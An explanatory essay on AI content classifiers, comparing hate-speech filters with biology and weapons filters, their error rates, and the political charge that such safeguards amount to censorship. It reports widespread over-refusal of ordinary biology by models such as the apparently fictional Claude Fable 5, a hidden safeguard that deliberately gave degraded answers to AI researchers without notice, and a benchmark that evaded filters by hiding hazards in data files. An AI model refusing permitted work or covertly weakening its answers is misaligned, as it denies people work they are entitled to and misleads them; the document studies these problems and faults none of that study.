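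The systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation endpoint, partly because Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate. The differences within each system are more informative. OpenAI's endpoint gave insults aimed at Christians an average of 0.81 and the same insults aimed at "woke people" 0.42, while Mistral's gave them 0.97 and 0.94. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's endpoint flags anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63. A site using Mistral's endpoint would therefore remove nearly all of these insults, while one using OpenAI's would probably leave up many of those aimed at "woke people".

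OpenAI's written definition of hate covers religion but doesn't mention political views, so its endpoint's lower score for political insults may follow from the policy rather than from a bias in favor of Christians. Across all seven systems, insults about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and insults about ideology 0.56. People will see that gap as unfair or correct depending on whether they think political groups deserve the same protection.

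The systems disagreed even more about friendly sentences. Mistral's endpoint scored statements praising members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Sentences that called people "great" but referred to them with an anti-Black slur scored 0.86 to 1.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.02 to 0.14 with OpenAI's endpoint. It is hard to say which scores are wrong, because praise for the Klan insults nobody directly, but many moderators would want to remove it.

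Template sentences are cruder than real abuse, and the general-purpose models received no definition of hate. A company using one of those models for moderation would normally supply its own policy, which should reduce the disagreement.

#### Political viewpoint

Language models can also moderate differently depending on the political perspective they adopt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them detect hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, the small Llama-3.1-8B flagged more hate speech against every target. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, each persona was more sensitive to hate speech against its own side.

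This shows that the models can apply a double standard if something in their instructions pushes them towards one, but not that any company's classifier leans left or right, because nobody deploys a moderator with a partisan persona. It is a little worrying that the larger models were more tribal.

#### Dialect

Later classifiers still have the dialect problem that researchers found in earlier ones. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. The second ratio could be large even if both scores were tiny, and a score affects a user only if it passes the threshold.

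Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added cues about the speaker's ethnicity to text and found that language models sometimes changed their verdict on whether it was hateful, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models were more consistent, so more capable models may be fairer.

Scale won't necessarily fix dialect bias, though. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative associations when only the dialect implied it. One reason may be that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. This is partly because automated toxicity filters remove it, so a biased filter can contribute to bias in models later trained on the filtered data.

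### Errors in biology filtering

In June 2026, by contrast, people complained that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered too easily. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes rare brain diseases), the model handed the question to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

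A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how trigger-happy they were. The tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
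| High-school maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions asked what happens to a population of giraffes when the environment favors tall ones. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions themselves were not the problem. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between high-school biology and virology, but not the contrast with maths and philosophy.

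Professional testers ran into the same filter. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the share of work affected depended on the subject matter:

- Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, saw about 8% of tasks fall back to Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them.
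- Vals AI, another testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The Vals AI tests also suggest how much a fallback matters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. Opus 4.8 must have supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers. A student with the fallback would hardly have noticed a difference, but a developer whose software had no fallback would have lost those answers.

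Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, so these results mostly show the filter working as intended. A blocked giraffe question is still harmless, and Anthropic itself counted such cases as false positives when it announced in August that retraining had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic did not publish the starting rate, so the share of biology questions that still trigger a fallback is unknown. If Fable 5 had been falling back on every biology question, an 85% cut would leave about one in seven, and if it had been falling back on a third of them, about one in 20.

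Working scientists benefited less because dual-use research stayed blocked. In September 2026, microbial genomics researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several AI models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Laboratories do this to remove the human DNA so they can identify the remaining microbes. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered.

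Quick, who wrote the question and knows the technique well, graded the answers. Opus 5 scored 75% and cost $2.15 to run. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its highest effort setting, scored 85% and cost five cents. A single prompt graded by one expert is only a rough guide to which model was best, but it is enough to show that the refusal didn't keep the information from anyone. Constantinides and Quick also found the filters inconsistent. Opus had refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

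#### Other companies

Models from companies other than Anthropic also refuse ordinary biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that asked for the same work on different targets. One prompt might ask for a protein that binds to EGFR, a human protein and a common target of cancer drugs. The most sensitive prompt in that set would ask for one that binds to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The table shows some of the results from May 2026.

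| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The last column measures how well a model tells benign prompts from dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 did best. Claude Opus did much worse in version 4.7 than in 4.6 because it refused more than twice as many benign prompts, and 4.6 already refused every dual-use one. Mistral Large 3 almost never refused a benign prompt, but only because it refused almost nothing. When Weidener and colleagues tried 15 prompts that any careful model should turn down, it refused once in 75 attempts.

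This way of scoring counts refusing the dual-use prompts as correct, which is debatable because the prompts also describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. A model that answered these prompts for a real scientist would be acting correctly.

Kimi's figures also look suspicious. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, the same model refused fewer than 30% of the risky prompts and hardly any of the harmless ones. The results may differ because the teams accessed the model differently or used different prompts.

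How often GPT-5.5 refuses harmless questions depends on the type of question. It refused more than half of Weidener and colleagues' benign prompts, which are professional protein-design tasks, but at most about 2% of Marshall and colleagues' harmless ones, which are mostly shorter and more conceptual. A protein engineer could therefore find its filter much stricter than a student would. Only Anthropic's strictest models refused many of Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 24% of them, mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones.

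*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all these refusals catch the dangerous requests, using AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The test had 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that hid a hazard. One routine task was a request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One hidden hazard was a plain request to produce the protein in an attached file, and the protein was a toxin.

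Nearly all of the 16 systems, each a combination of a model and agent software, refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for concealed hazards. Systems that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Most of the refusals came from filters outside the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

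The comparison is a little unfair to the filters, because the researchers deliberately kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks and put the evidence in data files, but a competent attacker would do the same. Wintermute and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. The pattern closely resembles the one in hate-speech classification, where the words are "gay" and "Jewish" instead of "toxin" and "pathogen". In both cases, a classifier that relies on words flags innocent people who use them and misses offenders who avoid them.

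Letting the model reason about the task might help. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the sample was small because the filters blocked many tasks before the agents could consider them.

Some failures come from gaps in the policy. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt on one dangerous topic, which they don't name for safety reasons. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the misses by the four strictest models. A company might fix this quickly by adding the topic to its rules, but changing the rules won't enable a text classifier to recognise a toxin from its sequence.

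### What the mistakes cost, and who pays

In the worked example, both classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges, but those errors don't affect all users equally. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's traffic concerns biology and that all 5,000 false weapons flags fall there. A biology question would then have a 5% chance of a false flag, a hundred times the average, while questions on other subjects would have none. A company that looked only at the overall rate could miss how often its filter wrongly flags biology questions.

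A 5% false-flag rate is a serious obstacle for an AI agent. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research task can end the whole task. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false flag that ends the task, an agent will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. A fallback model can finish the task if it is good enough, but a user who wanted the stronger model for its ability in biology loses that ability.

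When biology classifiers wrongly block requests, they affect scientists, clinicians and students, who share an interest in the subject but can be of any race or political party. These people mostly lose time and money, and sometimes research doesn't get done. Many can get around the problem by using another model or proving who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. A high-school student with a question about giraffes is unlikely to qualify, but can find the answer in a textbook.

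Hate speech classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag people who write in certain dialects or discuss certain groups, including members of those groups talking about themselves. On a social network, a false flag stops others from reading what these people wrote, and switching to another service may not help because their audience is on the first one. Repeatedly deleting a gay user's posts about being gay is also insulting in a way that blocking a question about cell membranes isn't. A false flag in a private chat does less harm because the user doesn't lose an audience, but it is still insulting.

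The two kinds of classifier also differ in what happens when they miss something. When a hate classifier misses an insult, it's the target who is harmed, and the groups most harmed by false flags can also get the least protection. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services too often flagged harmless posts by LGBTQ+ people and too often missed abuse against them. When a weapons filter misses a request, usually no harm follows. In the rare case where it does, the victims are likely to be people who never used the chatbot.

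People also agree more easily on what counts as an error in biology than in hate speech. Almost everyone would accept that a question about giraffes is harmless, and a panel of virologists could probably sort most laboratory questions by danger. When the danger depends on who is asking, a company can vet its users. Vetting does not help it decide whether a hate speech policy should protect "woke people" from insults. A company can measure how often its hate classifier departs from its policy, but if the public objects to the policy itself, a more accurate classifier would only enforce it more consistently.

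## What does the censorship charge say, and who makes it?

The censorship charge is that AI safety measures are a way to control what people may say, ask or learn. Many who make it spent years fighting social media companies over deleted posts, and they see filters for hate speech and filters for weapons information as parts of the same project. More accurate classifiers wouldn't satisfy most of them, because they object to who writes the rules.

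### How the two became one project

The investor Marc Andreessen made the connection early. In June 2023 his venture capital firm, a16z, published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen had sat on Facebook's board since 2008 and had watched the fights over "trust and safety" up close. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every platform restricts something, and nearly every society agrees on banning child pornography and incitement to violence.
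2. Once a company has a system for restricting even terrible content, officials and activists demand that it restrict more. In his words, the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".
3. The same worries about hate speech and misinformation are now moving from social media to AI, under the name of "alignment".
4. AI will probably become the control layer for everything else, so rules about what it may generate will matter far more than rules about posts.

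Andreessen used the word "alignment" in an unusual way. He said that people who feared AI would kill everyone used the term "AI safety", while those worried about harm to society used "AI alignment". Researchers generally use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and many work on it because they fear a catastrophe. A reader who learned the term from Andreessen would conclude that alignment research is just content moderation.

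Andreessen's censorship argument was about hate speech and misinformation, and he discussed weapons in a different part of the essay. He dismissed four of the five common fears about AI that he listed, but accepted that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He proposed enforcing existing laws, since making a bioweapon is already a crime, and using AI for defence, including biological defence. A classifier that stops a chatbot from helping with a bioweapon seems to be a defensive use of AI, though he didn't mention such filters.

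He also gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far, as Fortune (2023) noted. Critics got a famous example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Google blamed the way it had tuned the model, so the episode was better evidence of a slant in the model than in any filter.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen dropped the distinction between kinds of risk. He wrote that a "demoralization campaign" against technology goes by a dozen names, including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He named "speech control and thought control" as an enemy. Later, as a supporter of Donald Trump, he warned of a world run by an AI "programmed to lie", UnHerd reported.

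Republicans in Congress extended the charge to the government. In May 2024 the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report on the Biden White House's dealings with Facebook, Google and Amazon. According to the committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), officials spent months pressing the companies to remove books, videos and posts, some of them true. By the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response to the criticism.

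That December, committee staff carried the argument over to AI in a report called "Censorship's Next Frontier". They accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech, through regulation, research grants and cooperation with foreign regulators. They made four recommendations for the federal government:

- Stay out of companies' decisions about "misinformation" and "bias".
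- Stop funding research related to censorship.
- Stop working with other countries on AI rules that restrict lawful speech.
- Avoid needless regulation that gives officials leverage over AI companies.

The recommendation about leverage matters most for weapons filters, because an official who can delay a model over its biology safeguards could use the same power to object to its politics.

### The Trump administration's version

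In 2025 people with similar views were running American AI policy. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In the same speech he promised that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

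Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the word "censorship" to safety work most directly. In June 2025 he changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests AI models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

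Lutnick gave no example of the censorship. Under the same announcement, the renamed centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are much the same risks that AI companies' weapons and hacking filters address. FedScoop judged that the body's main role was more or less unchanged. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory".

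There is no contradiction if Lutnick was thinking of work on bias and misinformation and never counted weapons testing as censorship. In that case the administration had separated the two jobs in practice but not in its language. The administration went further in 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. By May it was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give Lutnick's renamed centre early access to theirs.

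### Sacks and Thompson on Fable 5

Sacks had recently left the czar's job for a seat on a presidential advisory council. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, he attacked the model's filters on the *All-In* podcast. He predicted that big technology companies would decide whether each user was "worthy", sort people into AI haves and have-nots, and censor what they received according to a profile, which he called "very Orwellian". MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, reported his remarks.

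His evidence included a question from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson had asked Fable 5 about a study linking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer, and the system had downgraded him to Claude Opus 4.8. Another user's question about mitochondria had set off the filter. Michael Morris, who directs MRC Free Speech America, compared the blocks to social media companies' conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic.

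These were silly things to block, but Sacks's description doesn't quite match how the filters work, because they react to what a request contains, whoever sends it. Trusted access, such as the vetting of partners for Mythos 5, is much closer to what he described.

Meanwhile, the government restricted Fable 5 more severely than any filter did. Three days after the launch, Anthropic turned the model off for all its customers. The company said the government had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, apparently because someone had found a way past the safeguards. If the complaint is about deciding who is worthy of AI, an order that excludes people by nationality is a better example than a filter's response to a question about mitochondria.

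Thompson's argument is more careful than Sacks's. He isn't part of the conservative campaign against content moderation, though he wrote in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* (2023) that he generally agreed with Andreessen's view of AI. His complaint in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (June 2026) is about power rather than opinions. He accepts that Mythos may be dangerous and that a cautious release was justified, but it bothers him that Anthropic keeps using safety to justify decisions that also help its business.

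His main example is a filter that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 at launch. It would have made the model less useful to people building large AI models of their own. Unlike with the biology and cybersecurity filters, Anthropic would not have told users when this one was applied. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After objections, the company agreed to send such requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

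Thompson infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build the most advanced models, and then that it wants the final say over AI in general. The second inference is a big step, because a company can refuse to help its competitors without wanting that kind of control, and Thompson doesn't begrudge Anthropic that refusal. Still, the planned safeguard is stronger evidence for his charge than any blocked biology question, because it would have invisibly restricted the people Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict. Thompson believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, which worries him more, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

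### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies called for slower development. As a first step, they promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Sacks disliked the idea from the start. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline the companies. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of AI were "becoming a panic".

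On September 18, an association of twelve research organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories on how the plan should work. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators would examine AI systems, serious incidents and the companies' training, deployment and safeguards. No AI company could own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they found. They would keep full editorial control.

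Sacks answered the same day on X with *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026). He argued that social media companies had set up trust-and-safety teams during panics over Russia and Covid, and that these teams had worked with left-wing groups to silence conservatives and dissidents. He wrote that the plan this time was to put "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sacks predicted that whenever the evaluators didn't get their way, they would go to the press, which would celebrate them as whistleblowers.

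This complaint differs from the one he made in June. Evaluators don't screen a chatbot's answers to users, and the conditions give them no power to choose which answers to block. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, is about the risk that AI models covertly work against their own developers. An evaluator studying that risk might work at a company for months without reading its rules on hate speech.

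Sacks does have a plausible mechanism, though. The evaluators would assess safeguards, presumably including classifiers, and publish their findings. A headline about a weapons filter that misses too much would hurt a company more than one about a filter that blocks too many biology students, so publication would mostly push companies towards stricter filters. Sacks's own alternative has the same problem, since a company liable for the damage from a chemical attack would also want to block as much chemistry as its customers would tolerate.

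Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, tried to show in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that the same people were involved in both fields. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to either banning or restoring Trump's account, including a seven-day delay on posts and a comprehension test for people who wanted to read posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI put him on a committee advising on grants for experiments in public participation, whose topics included how chatbots should treat public figures and disputed views.

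The link is real, and the reading test was a bad idea. But Ovadya's work at OpenAI concerned rules about speech and had little to do with weapons, so his career shows a move from social media moderation to chatbot moderation. The foundation also objects that the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has argued for open borders, but that has no obvious bearing on what a chatbot may answer.

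Other critics doubt the evaluators' independence without alleging censorship. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as the claims of cranks. He argues that many of the forum's members grew with effective altruist funding and share staff and board members with one another and with industry. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports similar complaints from the White House and the industry, and METR's reply that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. These complaints are good reasons to check evaluators for conflicts of interest. But they fit poorly with Sacks's picture of hostile minders, because an evaluator with close ties to a company is more likely to be too lenient with it.

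So far the evaluators have less power than he feared. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

### Four claims under one word

These critics use "censorship" to make at least four different claims. Someone can believe one and reject the others, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

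#### Filters favour a viewpoint

Anyone who writes a rule against hate speech or misinformation has to settle disputed questions, such as which groups to protect and which experts to believe. Andreessen argues that the people who write these rules come from a narrow group, American coastal elites, and that most of the world doesn't share their outlook. The rules could then favor one side even if everyone involved tried to be fair. When the same few chatbots help more than a billion people read and write, a small bias could shift public debate. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, adds that a company could sway politics just by denying its tools to lawful groups whose views it dislikes.

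A good way to test the charge is to ask a chatbot for essays on opposing sides of the same issue and count the refusals. The Future of Free Speech, a nonpartisan think tank at Vanderbilt University, tried this in early 2024. It gave several chatbots 140 prompts on controversial topics, and they refused about 40% of them. All the chatbots refused to write a post against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, while most agreed to write one in favor.

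That result supports the viewpoint claim, at least for the chatbots of early 2024. It doesn't show whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusals, and models have changed a lot since then. Audits of classifiers have had more mixed results. In Fasching and Lelkes' tests, OpenAI's endpoint scored insults against Christians as far more hateful than the same insults against "woke people", which is not what Andreessen would have predicted. The claim would be much weaker if current systems treated both sides of many such pairs alike.

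Defenders of weapons filters usually reply that refusing to help make a weapon suppresses no viewpoint. Instructions for making sarin contain no opinion, and a socialist and a libertarian who ask for them get the same refusal. Either can still have the chatbot write an essay arguing against weapons filters.

The reply is sound for a narrow weapons filter, but it doesn't defend the hate-speech rules, and it gets weaker as the filter gets broader. A filter that catches most virology could catch questions about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is a political dispute as well as a scientific one. Blocking the whole topic wouldn't favor either side by design, but it would help whichever side wanted less discussion. A tester could ask for the best case for and against a laboratory origin and compare how often each request triggers the filter.

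#### Companies decide who may know what

This claim can be true even if nobody is politically biased. The few companies that own the best models write the rules on dangerous knowledge, keep some of those rules secret and choose which users to trust. A professor at a well-known university can probably get vetted, while a self-taught biologist or a small laboratory in a poor country may not be able to. If AI becomes the main way people learn and do research, those left out will fall behind under criteria they never had a vote on. Sacks's complaint in June and Thompson's essay have this argument in common.

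Figures on who applies for trusted access and who gets it would help settle whether the critics are right. High rejection rates for qualified applicants without institutional backing would support the critics, as would more hidden restrictions like the one Anthropic dropped. Published criteria, appeals to someone outside the company, and similar approval rates for applicants with and without institutional backing would weaken their case.

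Defenders of the filters can reply that the knowledge is available elsewhere, in textbooks, from rival companies or from a fallback model, or that the filters keep attackers from getting help they couldn't get elsewhere. These replies can't both be true of the same question. The answer to a question about mitochondria is available elsewhere, so blocking it protects nobody. Blocking detailed help with a respiratory virus may well protect people by withholding something valuable.

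For that second kind of question, the critics are right that a company is deciding who gets help. The better defence is that someone has to make that decision. Suppliers of dangerous chemicals and pathogens also check their customers, and few people call that censorship. The comparison is weaker when the company sells advice instead of a substance, and when it alone decides whom to serve.

#### Machinery built for one use will serve another

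Andreessen's slippery slope is the best-known version of this claim, and the technology partly supports it. The expensive part of a filtering system is the one that reads every message and can stop an answer. Once that exists, a company with a policy-conditioned classifier can forbid a new topic by writing another page of rules. A weapons filter is the easiest kind to introduce, because almost nobody will defend a right to nerve-agent recipes, and other bans can easily be added to it later.

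Proving this claim would take dated versions of a company's policies and evidence that a system introduced to block weapons content later began to block lawful opinions. A new hate-speech rule alone wouldn't be enough, because the company might have added it even without the weapons system. If the weapons filters still blocked only weapons content after several years, or became narrower, that would be evidence against the claim.

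OpenAI's moderation system covered hate and harassment before it had any category for advice on crimes, which is the reverse of the order the claim predicts. Anthropic has narrowed Fable 5's biology filter since launch. These two cases show that expansion isn't inevitable, though they don't refute a prediction about the long run.

Andreessen accepts filters for child sexual abuse material, which need the same machinery. If any such system must end in political censorship, he ought to oppose those filters too. Removing the weapons filters would also leave the machinery in place at any company that still filtered speech.

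#### Governments press companies to suppress lawful speech

A government that cannot legally ban an opinion can still pressure a company to remove it. The company wants contracts, permits and goodwill, so a few angry phone calls may be enough, and there is no law to challenge in court. Chatbots would make this pressure harder to notice. When a social network deletes a post, its author usually finds out, but a chatbot user who gets a blander answer has nothing to compare it with. Greg Lukianoff heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that has defended people on the left and the right. He told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that government overreach was the most chilling threat in this area.

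The social media precedent is fairly strong. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressured the company over Covid content and that the pressure was wrong. He also wrote that Meta made its own decisions to remove content, so the letter is better evidence of pressure than of coercion.

For AI, the best evidence for the charge would be a message in which an official objects to a lawful answer and makes a threat or offers a favor, followed soon afterwards by a change in the filter. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the company may agree with the criticism. Pressure to block help with chemical weapons wouldn't support the charge unless it also led to lawful questions being blocked, which could easily happen given how much ordinary biology the filters have caught.

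Democrats reply that the Trump administration is itself the threat. In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) accused it of intimidating the press and chilling speech. In 2026 Platformer reported a related fear about AI, that officials could use a licensing system to block the release of models they considered "woke". Both parties therefore have reason to worry about giving officials a say over a model's answers, though each may worry mainly about how the other would use it.

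## Do filters built for one purpose spread to others?

Filters built for one purpose sometimes spread to others. Anthropic began by blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and about a year later it was also restricting people who wanted to copy its models or build rival ones. But those restrictions protected Anthropic's competitive position and did not target political opinions, which are the main concern of most people who call such filters censorship.

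The slippery-slope claim requires that the existing system make the next restriction easier to add or defend. Growth in what the filters cover doesn't prove this by itself, since Anthropic might have restricted copying even if it had never blocked a question about anthrax.

### Fable 5's new filters

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with the older weapons classifiers and new measures in four more areas:

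| Area | Anthropic's main concern | What happened to a flagged request at launch | Did it use a classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Mass-casualty attacks | Blocked | Yes, as on earlier models |
| Biology and chemistry generally | Expert teams developing new weapons | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Large-scale hacking | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Distillation | Copies of the model without safeguards | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
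| Frontier AI development | Speeding up less careful developers | A weakened answer, with no notice | Something had to detect the requests, but a separate mechanism weakened the answers |

The distillation classifier looks for attempts to collect material for training another model. According to Anthropic, on Opus 5 and 5.5 it blocks prompts that ask Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word or write its full chain of thought to an outside file. Users can still ask "why did you do that?" Neither model has a fallback for the blocked requests.

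Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* defends such measures on safety grounds, because whoever copies a model's abilities can release them without adequate safeguards. This argument is reasonable, since a biology filter on Fable 5 does little good if someone can download a copy with the same knowledge and no filter. But the classifier also protects reasoning about tax law, which is valuable to competitors but wouldn't help a terrorist. Nazaré Ventures (2026), in *AI Waves 13*, concluded that the filter protects the business and not the public. Nazaré has its own interest here, since it invests in a company that develops open models, and Anthropic could easily have both safety and commercial motives.

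### The hidden limits on AI research

The fifth, stranger measure targeted work such as building systems to train a large model across many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or switching on a small set of specially trained weights. This description follows the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced but Stratechery preserved.

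Anthropic estimates that the 0.03% of traffic affected was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If each of those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably send far more than average, which would make the share smaller.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI model why a training run keeps stalling and may waste a week on the plausible but deliberately poor answer it gives. According to Nazaré Ventures, the research platform alphaXiv objected that a researcher in this position can't tell whether a failure came from the idea, the code or the AI provider. A visible refusal at least lets the engineer look for help elsewhere.

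The protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they came from both Anthropic's usual critics and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, it is hard to see why the leading developer should be exempt.

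In the revised system card, Anthropic says it is particularly worried about helping others build equally risky systems without equivalent protections, though it is unsure how severe the risk is. Elsewhere in the card, it calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", an awkward name for something with a purely protective purpose. Anthropic also confirms that the measures altered the model's abilities while it ran. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

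Anthropic apologized and ended the secrecy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it for its limits, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. It now thinks hiding the safeguard was the wrong trade-off, though it warned that the visible fallback to Opus could produce more false positives.

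The restriction itself stayed in place. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, called the secrecy a serious mistake but argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable. Willison would have preferred that Anthropic drop the whole category. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compared the restriction to a hypothetical ban by Microsoft on using Windows to build competing applications. That comparison works well if the restriction is commercial, but less well if Anthropic is right about the danger, because a competing word processor isn't dangerous.

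The weapons filters didn't provide the mechanism for the hidden version, which Anthropic built outside its fallback system. They did make the replacement much easier, because Anthropic already had software that could intercept a request, hand it to Opus and tell the user, so the company could announce the switch almost at once.

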